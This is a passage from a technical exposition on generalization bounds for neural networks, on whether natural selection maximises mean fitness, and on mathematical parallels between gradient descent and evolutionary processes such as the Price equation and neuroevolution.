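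The same thing happened when Nagarajan and Kolter used SGD to train a ReLU network to tell apart points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other. The network's test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them.

The argument applies to bounds that limit the difference between training and population loss in both directions. Hoeffding's inequality works equally well in both, so giving simple models more weight does not avoid the problem. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few weights and a good bound, but training produced a different classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that compressing a real network may likewise remove this kind of noise. If so, Wilson's explanation could be right about the compressed network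 but incomplete for the original. Their result does not rule out useful uniform bounds for networks trained with an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

In an experiment with five-layer networks trained on MNIST with one example per step, using ten times as much data cut the test error to less than half but made bounds based on the size of the weights almost five times as large. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

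### Stability

Another approach avoids uniform convergence by studying the training procedure itself. A procedure is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the resulting model's loss on any example. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) shows that if this change is at most ε, averaged over the procedure's random choices, then the expected gap is also at most ε. This is because a training example and a new one come from the same source and differ only in that the model has trained on one of them, so the expected gap equals the average effect that training on an example has on its loss.

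To bound this effect for SGD, Hardt and colleagues compare two runs that make the same random choices on data sets differing in one example. Suppose that each step uses one example, the loss is convex with smoothness constant K, no gradient is longer than G, and η is at most 2/K. A step on a shared example never moves the two runs further apart. A step on the differing example, which happens with probability 1/n, adds at most 2ηG to their distance. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2ηGT/n, and since the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance,

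expected gap ≤ 2ηG²T/n.

With G = 1 and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten. More steps lower the training loss but weaken the guarantee, so there is a best time to stop. If the curvature stays above some γ > 0 everywhere, training repeatedly brings the two runs back toward each other, and the bound is 2G²/(γn) for any number of steps. This result also assumes each step keeps the weights within a bounded region.

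Without convexity, a step on a shared example can increase the distance between the two runs by a factor of up to 1 + ηK. Hardt and colleagues control this growth by shrinking the learning rate like c/t at step t. The runs stay identical until SGD draws the differing example, which usually takes a long time, and by then the steps are small. For K = 100, G = 1 and c = 0.01, the guaranteed gap after one pass through 50,000 examples is about 0.001. But the learning rates over that pass add up to only 0.11, so the weights can move at most that far in total. The guarantee weakens quickly as c increases.

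Zhang and colleagues object that uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so if a run is long enough to fit random labels, its guarantee must be poor for true labels too. In their experiments, fitting random labels took only a small multiple of the usual training time. The bound can still be useful for shorter runs. Hardt and colleagues' theorem also requires a single K, which ordinary networks do not have.

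Chandramoorthy and colleagues point out that such bounds become vacuous when the weights never settle. They instead compare the long-run average loss of two procedures whose data differ in one example. If this average changes little and does not depend on the starting weights, the average gap is small too. In their experiments with image classifiers and corrupted data, the speed at which the running average of the loss converged correlated with performance on new data.

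### Blurring the weights

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network whose weights are drawn afresh from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Before seeing the data, one fixes another distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average gap ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(2(n − 1))),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. It replaces ln(1/P(h)) in the earlier bound. If P is a standard normal distribution for one weight, restricting the weight to a spread of 0.001 around zero costs 6.4, but allowing a spread of 0.5 costs only 0.3. A network whose weights can vary a lot without harming its predictions therefore gets a better bound.

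Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to obtain useful bounds for networks with far more weights than examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Starting from the weights SGD found, they used gradient descent to adjust the centre and spread of Q to minimise a version of the bound. They centred P on the random initial weights, which do not depend on the data.

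Their results for a network with one hidden layer of 600 neurons were:

| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the SGD network | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Test error of the blurred network | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Bound on the blurred network's error | 16.1% | vacuous |

With true labels, the divergence is about 0.01 nats per weight, whereas specifying a 16-bit weight exactly takes about 11. The error bounds for larger networks were similar, up to 22.3% for one with 2.4 million weights. These bounds are well above the measured errors, and they apply to the blurred networks rather than those that SGD produced. Still, they show that the SGD solutions lie in a large region of weights that also perform fairly well. Dziugaite and Roy suspect that SGD finds good solutions only where such regions exist, but they did not prove that it reaches them.

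### Bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, returned to the bound based on file size and applied it to models with up to 800 million weights or more. They had to deal with three problems:

- **Dependent tokens.** They counted each document as one example, assuming that the documents are independent.
- **Unbounded loss.** The loss −log₂ p grows without limit as p approaches zero. They therefore mixed the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing. If the share is 10% and there are 50,000 possible tokens, no loss can exceed 18.9 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to any loss.
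- **File size.** They started from random weights, which a computer can regenerate from a short seed, and allowed training to change them only in a small number of directions. They then stored the changes at low precision.

The last problem is severe when each document counts as one example. The training text had about 9 billion tokens, so if documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 9 million examples. A bound of 0.1 on the gap in error rate would then require compressing the model to a file of about 32 kilobytes. Lotfi and colleagues still obtained bounds better than random guessing, and the bounds were better for larger models. But *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) notes that the models with useful bounds were compressed versions of GPT-2 that produced ungrammatical text.

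A bound can count tokens instead if it covers a different quantity. For a fixed model, the loss on each token minus its expected value given the preceding text averages zero, whatever that text was. Azuma's inequality gives a bound like Hoeffding's for such differences, even if they are not independent. The figure of 0.24 for ten billion weights and a trillion tokens then becomes valid, but it applies to new next tokens after the passages in the training text, not to entirely new documents. *Unlocking Tokens* reports useful token-level bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights.

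The basic formula's bound does not improve with model size if the ratio of tokens to weights stays the same. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per weight, the bound is 0.53 with 16-bit weights and 0.26 with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights to 4 bits may raise the loss. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives a bound that improves with size for two reasons. The loss varies less from token to token in larger models, so its average is more reliable, and larger models lose less performance when their weights are rounded.

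### Using each example only once

If training never reuses an example, SGD descends the population loss directly. The current weights depend only on earlier examples, so the gradient on a new example equals, on average, the gradient of the population loss. The theorems about SGD then apply to the population loss if it meets their conditions.

This argument fails when an example is reused. Suppose that X is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the loss is ½(w − X)², so the population loss is lowest at w = 0. If w starts at 0 and η = 0.1, a step on X = 1 moves w to 0.1. A second step on the same example moves w further from the minimum, to 0.19, while a step on a new example moves it back to 0.09 on average. As Hardt and colleagues note, the classical guarantees for SGD on new data therefore require each example to be used at most once. Their stability bounds extend the analysis to several passes.

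Single-pass training also gives a simple estimate of the population loss, because the loss on a new batch, measured before the step, is right on average for the current weights. A test set works the same way, because it is used to evaluate only one model, chosen without looking at the test data. In the formula for finite sets, ln|H| is then zero, and 10,000 test examples limit the gap to about 0.012 with 95% probability. For a particular network, this guarantee is much better than the theoretical bounds above, though it doesn't explain why the network does well.

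Developers often train language models on most of their text only once, but some passages are duplicated, so later batches are not entirely new. The argument also does not guarantee a low population loss, because SGD may approach a poor stationary point of that loss, as it may with the training loss. Adam's bias remains even if every example is new.

### What the optimiser contributes

The bounds for finite sets, the file-size bounds and the PAC-Bayes bounds hold for any method of finding the weights, even random guessing, so they are not evidence that gradient descent itself helps on unseen data. The optimiser may still matter by leading to weights that compress well or still work when random noise is added, but showing this requires separate evidence, such as the results on implicit bias. Wilson doubts that the randomness of SGD is essential here, citing a study in which full-batch gradient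 descent trained large image classifiers nearly as well.

The stability bounds and the single-pass argument both depend on the optimiser. The bounds come from tracking its steps, and the single-pass argument requires each step to follow an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Both work best under conditions that ordinary training often doesn't meet, such as small steps or data that never repeat.

### The same source and the same loss

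All these guarantees assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. If 20% of the new examples come from elsewhere, the model might be wrong on all of that 20%, and the 16.6% bound on CIFAR-10 error would rise to 33%. If all the new examples come from elsewhere, these theorems guarantee nothing about the model's accuracy on them.

The guarantees also apply only to the measured loss. A model with a low next-token loss predicts text well, including the false statements in it. Even for the measured loss, the guarantee is an average over the source, so a classifier with 1% error could be wrong on every example of a kind that makes up 1% of the data. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier is wrong on only about 3 new examples in 100,000, but anyone who knows its training set can construct an equally large set of inputs, all of which it misclassifies.

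## Whether natural selection maximises fitness

Biologists have argued for almost a century about whether natural selection maximises anything. The usual candidate is mean fitness, the average reproductive success in a population. Mean fitness never falls in the simplest models, so claim 1 holds for it there, but in some slightly more complicated models selection makes it fall or cycle.

### One generation of selection

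Let p be a type's share of the population, w its fitness (the average number of offspring per member) and w̄ the mean fitness. If offspring are of the same type as their parents, the type's share in the next generation is

p′ = p·w/w̄.

If two equally common types have fitness 1.0 and 1.1, mean fitness is 1.05, and the fitter type's share grows in one generation from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.1/1.05 = 0.524. This raises the mean to 1.0524. The rise of 0.0024 is the variance in fitness, 0.0025, divided by the old mean. The rise follows the same formula for any number of types with fixed fitness, because the new mean is the average squared fitness divided by the old mean. Variance is never negative, so the mean can't fall, and it stops rising only when all the types present are equally fit.

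The fittest type present therefore eventually takes over. If the type with fitness 1.1 starts as one individual in a million, it makes up half the population after about 145 generations. But selection cannot introduce a type that is absent, so by itself it finds only the best of the types present at the start.

The formula also ignores chance, which matters in finite populations. Dawson (2017) points out in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* that even very fit types can disappear by accident. For example, if a single mutant and each of its descendants leave a Poisson-distributed number of surviving offspring with a mean of 1.1, the mutant's line has an 82% chance of dying out.

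### Fisher's fundamental theorem

If reproduction is continuous, type i has a growth rate fᵢ instead of a number of offspring, and its share changes according to the replicator equation,

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

where f̄ is the mean growth rate. With constant growth rates, the mean rises at a rate exactly equal to the variance.

Ronald Fisher made a much broader claim in 1930, his "fundamental theorem of natural selection": the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Many readers took "increase in fitness" to mean the total change in mean fitness. Baez (2021) notes in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that the theorem, read this way, is true only under very restrictive conditions.

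The variance in Fisher's theorem is only the part that comes from adding up the average effects of individual genes, so fitness can vary within a population without selection raising the mean. Suppose that organisms with two different versions of a gene, A and a, have fitness 1, while those with two copies of the same version have fitness 0.8. If A and a are equally common and mating is random, half of the population has each fitness, so the total variance is 0.01. But A and a do equally well on average, so the variance that counts in the theorem is zero, neither version spreads, and the mean stays at 0.9.

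George Price proposed a different reading in 1972, which Warren Ewens and A. W. F. Edwards later developed. On their account, Fisher meant only part of the change in mean fitness. Baez puts the idea in terms of the replicator equation, where the change has two parts:

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ(dpᵢ/dt) + Σ pᵢ(dfᵢ/dt).

The first part comes from the changing shares and always equals the variance. The second comes from changes in the growth rates, which may depend on the other types in the population. Fisher called this kind of change a deterioration of the environment, which he took to include the rest of the population.

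On this reading, the theorem is exact, but the second part can be negative and larger in magnitude than the first. Ewens concluded that the theorem "does not provide the substantial biological statement that Fisher claimed". He seems right about whether selection maximises mean fitness, since the theorem does not determine whether the mean rises or falls.

### Selection as gradient ascent

When growth rates are constant, selection also follows the gradient of mean fitness, provided that one measures distance in a suitable way. In the metric that Shahshahani introduced, a small change in the shares has squared length

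Σ (change in pᵢ)²/pᵢ.

A rise from 1% to 2% contributes 50 times as much to this sum as a rise from 50% to 51%, so the gradient changes the shares of rare types slowly. Consider three types with growth rates 3, 2 and 1 and shares of 1%, 49% and 50%. Under ordinary distance, steepest ascent would raise the first share, lower the third equally fast and leave the second alone. The replicator equation, which is exactly the gradient in Shahshahani's metric, gives rates of 0.015, 0.240 and −0.255, so at first the second-best type gains most of what the worst one loses.

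Harper (2009), in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory*, states that selection is gradient ascent in this metric on a function V of the shares if the growth rates are the partial derivatives of V. V then rises at a rate equal to the variance. For constant growth rates, V is mean fitness. If fitness is symmetric, meaning that type i gains as much from meeting type j as j gains from meeting i, V is half the mean fitness, so the mean rises at twice the variance.

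Symmetric fitness is a natural assumption for a single gene under random mating, because an organism with versions A and a usually has the same fitness whichever parent supplied the A. In the example above, selection moves the population to equal shares of A and a, where mean fitness is 0.9. This is the highest possible under random mating, although a population in which every organism had both versions would have a mean fitness of 1.

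Shahshahani's metric is not an arbitrary choice, which matters because gradient ascent in some metric or other would mean little, for the reasons given in the first section. Harper shows that it is the Fisher information metric, which statisticians use to measure how easily data can distinguish two nearby probability distributions. Up to a constant factor, it is the only metric that stays the same when the data are replaced by a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about an unknown quantity.

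Gradient ascent can still end at a poor peak. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, discuss types that help only their own kind, so each type's growth rate is a constant times its share of the population. With two such types and constants 3 and 1, the first takes over only if its initial share is above a quarter. If that share is below a quarter, the second takes over, and mean fitness never falls but ends at 1 instead of 3.

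### When fitness depends on the other types

The prisoner's dilemma is a case where selection lowers the mean. Individuals meet at random, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector 5. If x is the share of cooperators, their average payoff is 3x and that of defectors is 1 + 4x, so the mean is

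3x² + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x².

Defectors always have higher fitness than cooperators, by 1 + x, so the share of cooperators, x, falls towards zero. Mean fitness falls with it, from near 3 to 1. At x = 0.9, the first part of the change in mean fitness equals the variance in fitness, 0.325. The second part is −0.530, because every individual loses fitness as cooperators become rarer. Mean fitness therefore falls at a rate of 0.205.

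Bratus and colleagues point out that mean fitness depends only on the symmetric part of the payoffs. Suppose that a cooperator and a defector who meet get 2.5 each instead of 0 and 5. The mean is still 1 + 3x − x² for every x, but cooperators now do better than defectors, and selection raises the mean to 3. Two populations can thus have the same mean fitness at every x while selection moves them in opposite directions.

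Selection can also settle at a point where mean fitness is below its maximum. Bratus and colleagues analyse a ring of three types, each of which grows only with the help of the one before it. When the strengths of this help are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the population always settles at the same mixture, where mean fitness is 0.098, although another mixture has a mean fitness of 0.101. The process has a Lyapunov function, but it is not mean fitness.

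They also state that an evolutionarily stable mixture is always a strict local maximum of mean fitness, which is not true in general. A mixture is evolutionarily stable if it does better against any slightly different mixture than that mixture does against itself. Suppose two hawks that meet get −1 each, two doves get 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. An equal mixture of hawks and doves is evolutionarily stable and has a mean fitness of 0.5. But if x is the share of hawks, mean fitness is 1 − 2x², so it would rise if there were slightly fewer hawks. Their proof shows that mean fitness curves downwards at an evolutionarily stable mixture, but not that its slope there is zero.

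Harper shows that the relative entropy between a given mixture of types and the population's current mixture falls along every nearby path if and only if the given mixture is evolutionarily stable, at least when it contains all types. Selection therefore has a Lyapunov function near such a mixture, but writing it down requires already knowing the mixture towards which the population is heading.

In a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 3, a draw 2 and a loss 1, the mean fitness is 2 whatever the shares of the three strategies. If rock is common, paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again. Under the replicator equation, the product of the three shares stays constant because the three fitnesses always add up to three times the mean. The population therefore cycles forever, so no function of the shares can keep rising.

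When generations don't overlap, the cycles widen. If the shares of rock, paper and scissors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one generation multiplies them by 0.95, 1.15 and 0.90. These factors average 1, and unequal positive numbers that average 1 have a product below 1. The product of the shares therefore shrinks every generation, and the population gets closer to losing one of its types.

### Mutation and recombination

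When offspring can differ from their parents, mean fitness can fall even if each type's fitness is constant. For instance, any mutation lowers the mean in a population made up entirely of the fittest type. According to Dawson, selection with mutation is still gradient ascent in Shahshahani's metric only when, for each type, all other types have the same chance of mutating to it. Even then, the function that rises is mean fitness plus a term that favours keeping every type present. Under other patterns of mutation, the types' shares of the population can cycle.

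Recombination has a similar effect. Sexually produced offspring can inherit one gene from one parent and a second gene from the other, which breaks up combinations that work well. Suppose that the combinations AB and ab have fitness 1, while Ab and aB have fitness 0.5. A population with equal shares of AB and ab has a mean fitness of 1 and no fitness differences for selection to act on. Half of all random matings are between AB and ab, and if the genes recombine freely, half of the offspring of those matings are Ab or aB. These make up a quarter of the next generation, so the mean drops to 0.875. If AB and ab remain equally common, the mean keeps falling to about 0.82, where selection removes the bad combinations as fast as recombination creates them. If one of the two becomes more common than the other, it eventually takes over and the mean returns to 1.

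In 1964 Patrick Moran argued that with two genes there is in general no landscape of mean fitness that populations climb. Dawson reports a stronger result by Ethan Akin for the simplest model with two genes, selection and recombination. The model is not in general a gradient system, and for some fitness values the population cycles.

### Change instead of progress

Baez keeps the variance in Fisher's theorem but replaces the rise in mean fitness with the speed at which the shares change. In Shahshahani's metric, the squared speed is Σ (dpᵢ/dt)²/pᵢ. Substituting the replicator equation turns this into Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)², which is the variance in fitness. The result holds no matter how the growth rates depend on the population. In the rock-paper-scissors example, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the variance is 0.04 and the speed is 0.2, while mean fitness does not change.

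Baez concludes that variance in fitness causes change but not necessarily progress. He also observes that nearly any set of equations for how positive quantities change can be rewritten in this form by calling each quantity's relative growth rate its fitness. The theorem is therefore too general to distinguish natural selection from other processes, and it doesn't specify a direction of change.

Frank (2009), in *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information*, interprets the same quantity more ambitiously. He treats changes in the shares as measurements of the environment and derives Fisher's theorem by assuming that heredity captures as much of the resulting information as possible. He leaves open whether this link is a deep fact or only an interesting analogy.

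### Individuals as maximisers

Many biologists who study behaviour do not ask whether mean fitness rises. They assume that animals act as if each were trying to maximise its own fitness, then work out, for example, how long a bird should search one bush before moving to the next. Alan Grafen's formal Darwinism project, which he began around 1999, tries to justify this assumption mathematically. It links equations for gene frequencies to an optimisation problem in which an individual chooses the fittest of the traits available to it. There are four links:

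1. If every individual has the best available trait, selection changes no gene's frequency, and no available trait could spread if a mutation introduced it.
2. If all individuals fall equally short of the best, selection changes no frequencies, but a better trait would spread.
3. If individuals differ in fitness, the expected change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with relative fitness.
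4. If selection changes no frequencies and no available trait could spread, every individual has the best trait.

None of this requires mean fitness to rise. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is each individual's best choice whatever the others do, so the population ends with everyone choosing optimally and a mean fitness of 1. Grafen later extended the project to social behaviour, where the quantity to maximise is inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction.

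Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte objected that the links do not show that selection tends to produce optimal individuals. The fourth link concerns a population that no available trait could invade, which is a much stronger condition than a genetic equilibrium. For example, the gene with versions A and a is stable when each version has a frequency of one half, yet half of the population then has fitness 0.8 when 1 is possible. A trait that gave everyone fitness 1 and bred true would spread, but such a trait may never arise genetically.

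Jonathan Birch argued in 2016 that neither these links nor the modern reading of Fisher's theorem establishes a biologically significant maximisation principle. He suggested looking instead for principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions. Bratus and colleagues have the same aim for the replicator equation.

Grafen replies that his project never claimed that populations reach an optimum or that their mean fitness rises. Its aim is to make precise why biologists may treat organisms as if they were designed to maximise fitness. He also values Fisher's theorem more than Ewens does, because it isolates the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to selection, and that part explains adaptation. This reply answers the charge that counterexamples about mean fitness refute him, but it doesn't answer Okasha's objection, because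 a biologist who assumes that a real animal behaves optimally needs some reason to think that selection has already made its behaviour optimal.

### How long the climb takes

Even if each genotype's fitness stays constant and every step increases fitness, a population may not reach a fitness peak in any realistic time. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studied populations in which each new mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises. Such a population changes one gene at a time, and each change increases its fitness. If the better version of each gene is the same whatever the other genes are, the population reaches the single peak in at most n steps, where n is the number of genes.

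Interactions between genes can make the climb far longer. In the NK model, each gene's contribution to fitness depends on that gene and K others. Kaznatcheev proved that for K = 2 there are landscapes and starting genotypes from which every uphill path to a peak, even a local one, takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of genes and c is a positive constant. Most computer scientists believe that certain search problems have no efficient solution, though nobody has proved it. Kaznatcheev also showed that if they are right, any process that evolution might use, even with sex and large, varied populations, will fail to find a local peak quickly on some NK landscapes with K = 2.

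The climb can also be slow on a landscape with a single peak and short paths to it. Kaznatcheev adapted a result about linear programming to landscapes of n genes where an uphill path of at most n steps leads to the peak from every genotype. On some of them, a population that takes improving mutations at random will almost certainly need at least e^(c·n^(1/3)) steps, where c is another constant. If c were 1, that would be about 22,000 steps for 1,000 genes and 3 × 10⁴³ for a million.

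More recently, researchers have asked how simple the interactions can be before this happens. If they form a tree, with genes interacting only in pairs and no closed loops, every uphill path takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 genes. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, constructed landscapes with sparse interactions on which every uphill path from a certain start is exponentially long. One can list the genes so that a window of four, moved along the list once, covers every interaction. Other algorithms can find the highest peak of such a landscape efficiently, so the difficulty comes from going uphill one step at a time. Kaznatcheev and Volgering conjecture that a window of three is too narrow to make every path long.

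These are worst cases, and nobody knows how common they are in nature. When Kaznatcheev reviewed the experiments in 2013, the largest completely measured landscape had only six genes or sites. In one long-running experiment he cites, *E. coli* bacteria were still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. But by one estimate, as few as 100 beneficial mutations had spread in the first 20,000 generations, and the bacteria may have been moving between easily reached peaks. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes his 2019 paper in *Genetics*, which argues that on hard landscapes selection weakens slowly but never runs out of improvements, a pattern consistent with such experiments. Kaznatcheev advises against assuming that organisms are at local peaks, and recommends describing them as "adapting to"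 their surroundings rather than "adapted for" them.

Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability, published in 2009, offers another way to study speed. It treats an organism as a circuit that responds to its surroundings, and its fitness as how often the response agrees with an ideal one. A class of ideal responses is evolvable if mutation and selection can get close to any of them with a reasonable number of organisms and generations. Later work showed that evolvability is equivalent to a restricted kind of machine learning in which the learner receives only averages over many cases.

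Some simple responses cannot evolve under this definition. Suppose the ideal is to respond whenever an odd number of signals in some fixed set are on, and that each of 100 signals is on half the time. An organism that uses the wrong set agrees with the ideal in exactly half of all cases, even if its set differs by only one signal. Selection therefore cannot favour sets that are closer to the right one, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets to try.

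## Gradient descent and selection processes compared

Natural selection changes the make-up of a population, whereas gradient descent changes a single set of weights. They still share a mathematical form, which follows from an equation George Price published in 1970. This form alone guarantees very little, but some kinds of mutation and selection follow the gradient of a loss on average.

### The Price equation

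Suppose that a share qᵢ of a population has the trait value θᵢ, and let wᵢ be that type's fitness divided by the mean fitness. Selection changes the share to wᵢqᵢ. Offspring may also differ from their parents, by Δθᵢ on average. The mean of the trait therefore changes by

Σ wᵢqᵢ(θᵢ + Δθᵢ) − Σ qᵢθᵢ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)θᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔθᵢ.

Because w averages 1, the first sum on the right is the covariance of fitness and trait. The second is the average change from parent to offspring, weighted by fitness. This gives the Price equation:

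change in mean trait = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ).

For example, suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall with a relative fitness of 0.8, and half are 20 cm tall with a relative fitness of 1.2. The covariance is 1, so selection raises the mean height from 15 to 16 cm. If all offspring grow 0.5 cm shorter than their parents, the second term is −0.5 and the mean rises only to 15.5 cm.

Frank rewrites the covariance as the variance of the trait times the slope of a straight line that predicts fitness from the trait. For the plants, the variance is 25 and the slope is 0.04 per cm, so the product is again 1. With several traits, the variance becomes a covariance matrix M and the slopes become a vector f. Biologists call the product Mf the Lande equation. It implies that selection can change a trait that has no effect on fitness. For example, if leaf width has a covariance of 5 with height, it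 rises by 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 as taller plants spread.

Let b stand for the change from parent to offspring, and ξ for random noise that averages zero. The result is what Frank calls the force-metric-bias law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

If the population clusters tightly around its mean, the slopes approach the gradient of fitness at that point. The same equation can then describe a single set of weights, with a matrix M that the designer of the algorithm chooses:

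| Process | Force f | Metric M | Bias b | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on traits | Slopes of fitness on the traits | Covariance of the traits | Change from parent to offspring | Chance in reproduction |
| SGD | −∇L | η times the identity | None | Mini-batch error |
| Newton's method | −∇L | Inverse of the Hessian | None | None |
| Adam | −∇L | η/(√v̂ + ε) for each weight | Earlier gradients in the running average | Mini-batch error |

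In the one-weight network from the first section, the slope at w = 0 is −8 and the curvature is 5. Newton's method therefore steps by 8/5 = 1.6, straight to the minimum.

Selection can come close to a Newton step without computing any derivatives, as Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, showed. They assume normally distributed traits and growth rates that are a quadratic function of the traits. After selection has acted for a time t, the mean has moved by

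(Σ⁻¹/t + C)⁻¹∇f,

where Σ is the initial covariance matrix, ∇f is now the gradient of the growth rate, and C is its curvature with the sign reversed. Suppose there is one trait with variance 1, C = 2, and the mean starts 3 units from the optimum. The mean moves 0.5 units by t = 0.1 and 2.86 units by t = 10, while a Newton step would cover all 3. In a finite population, however, long selection leaves only a few variants, and the normal approximation breaks down. Otwinowski and LaMont found that an intermediate amount of selection reveals most about the curvature.

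### What the law leaves open

Frank acknowledges that his law is only a way of dividing a change into parts. Price's equation defines relative fitness as a type's new share divided by its old share, so it holds for every change in the shares, whatever caused it. Frank's law is just as flexible because b can include anything the other terms do not explain, so the law fits even an algorithm that raises the loss at every step.

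A guarantee requires further conditions. If M is positive definite and the steps are small, the term Mf improves performance by about f·Mf, which is positive. Claim 1 then holds if b and ξ are too small to cancel this gain. They are often large enough to cancel it. Mutation can lower mean fitness, and momentum can move the weights to a higher loss. Frank adds that Mf gives the largest improvement of any step of the same length. This is true if M also determines how length is measured, but under every metric the steepest-descent step gives the largest improvement for its length.

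The law also does not predict that Adam can converge to a point other than the minimum. One can assign this effect to b only after working it out by other means.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls the law "taxonomic rather than generative". It can sort the parts of an optimiser into four terms, but it does not show what fitness function or mode of reproduction would produce that optimiser, or whether the optimiser could simulate evolution. Grimmer objects especially to the noise, which Frank adds to complete the law instead of deriving it from chance in reproduction. These objections seem right, and answering them requires theorems about particular processes.

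### Mutations that follow the gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a process that uses a single network, not a population. It changes each weight by a random amount with variance σ² and then computes the new loss. If the loss has not risen, the process keeps the change. If the loss has risen by ΔL, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔL), where β sets how strict the test is.

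To see where this leads, compare a small mutation s that raises the loss by a with its mirror image −s, which lowers the loss by about a. The process always keeps −s, but keeps s with a probability of only about 1 − βa. On average, the pair moves the weights by −½βas. Averaging over all mutations gives

average step = −(βσ²/2)∇L,

which is a gradient descent step with learning rate βσ²/2. The match is exact only as σ shrinks to zero, though simulations by Whitelam and colleagues showed close agreement for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

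Individual runs also have noise with variance σ² in each weight. Whitelam and colleagues give a formula in which the average loss always falls, but for finite β it omits an equally large term for this noise. At a minimum, where the gradient is zero, the network keeps almost every small mutation, so the average loss rises. If the loss is quadratic in N weights, the average loss settles N/(2β) above its minimum. With a million weights, getting within 0.01 of the minimum loss would require a β of 50 million.

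If β is infinite, selection rejects every mutation that raises the loss, so the loss is a Lyapunov function. The average step still points down the gradient, but its length is σ/√(2π) however steep the slope is.

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) consider a search that tries many random changes and keeps the best. They adapted it from a model in population genetics in which each new mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises. As the number of tries goes to infinity and the size of the changes goes to zero, the best change converges to the SGD step on the same mini-batch, provided the loss is smooth nearby and its gradient is not zero.

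The number of tries that random search needs is a serious obstacle when a network has many weights. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a given angle of the gradient. The chance of being within 45 degrees is 15% with three weights, but only about 7 in 10¹⁷ with 100 weights. Poorly aligned steps can still make progress, but with a million weights, the best of 1,000 random directions typically lowers the loss only about 0.3% as much as an equally small step down the gradient.

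### SGD as a simulation of evolution

Grimmer starts from the biology instead. In his model, a large population reproduces asexually, and each offspring's genes differ from its parent's by random amounts with variance μ². Fitness depends on an individual's genes and the environment, but not on the rest of the population. If the loss is minus the logarithm of fitness, one generation of selection moves the mean of a small, normally distributed group by

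−V∇L,

where V is the group's variance. The variance thus acts as the learning rate. Mini-batches correspond to an environment that changes from one generation to the next.

Mutation adds μ² to the variance in every generation, and the group would soon be too spread out for the formula. Grimmer therefore follows only a randomly chosen part of the group. The means of the possible parts differ, so this choice shifts the mean at random. The shift has variance

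W = μ² − (V_next − V).

SGD with exactly this much added noise simulates one line of descent. At a constant learning rate, the noise has variance μ² at every step. If μ² is 0.0001 and the learning rate drops from 0.010 to 0.009, the noise at that step must have variance 0.0011. The learning rate cannot rise by more than μ² in one step, because the noise would then need a negative variance.

Newton's method and other methods that rescale the gradient also qualify, with suitable safeguards and a matching covariance matrix for the noise. The matrix must not depend on the gradient at the current point. Adam's does, and Adam also adds momentum as a separate term. Grimmer's modified version of Adam computes the scaling from earlier gradients only and replaces the momentum term with extra variance in the direction of the momentum.

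Ordinary training does not meet the theorem's conditions. Mini-batch noise generally doesn't have the required form, and the product of learning rate and curvature must be far below 1, but it is about 2 at the edge of stability. A single run also represents only one lineage. Recovering the whole population requires simulating many lineages and weighting each by its accumulated fitness.

Grimmer criticises Whitelam and colleagues for taking their acceptance rule from physics, where β is the inverse of temperature. In their process, the learning rate can fall over time only if the temperature rises or the mutations shrink, and neither change has an obvious biological meaning. He considers Kucharavy and colleagues' approach more faithful to biology but notes that it covers only plain SGD. All these results hold only for small steps, which matters more for guarantees about training than where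 the acceptance rule comes from.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies combine information from many random changes instead of keeping only the best. They draw random vectors e whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1, measure the loss at w + σe, and average the product

L(w + σe)e/σ.

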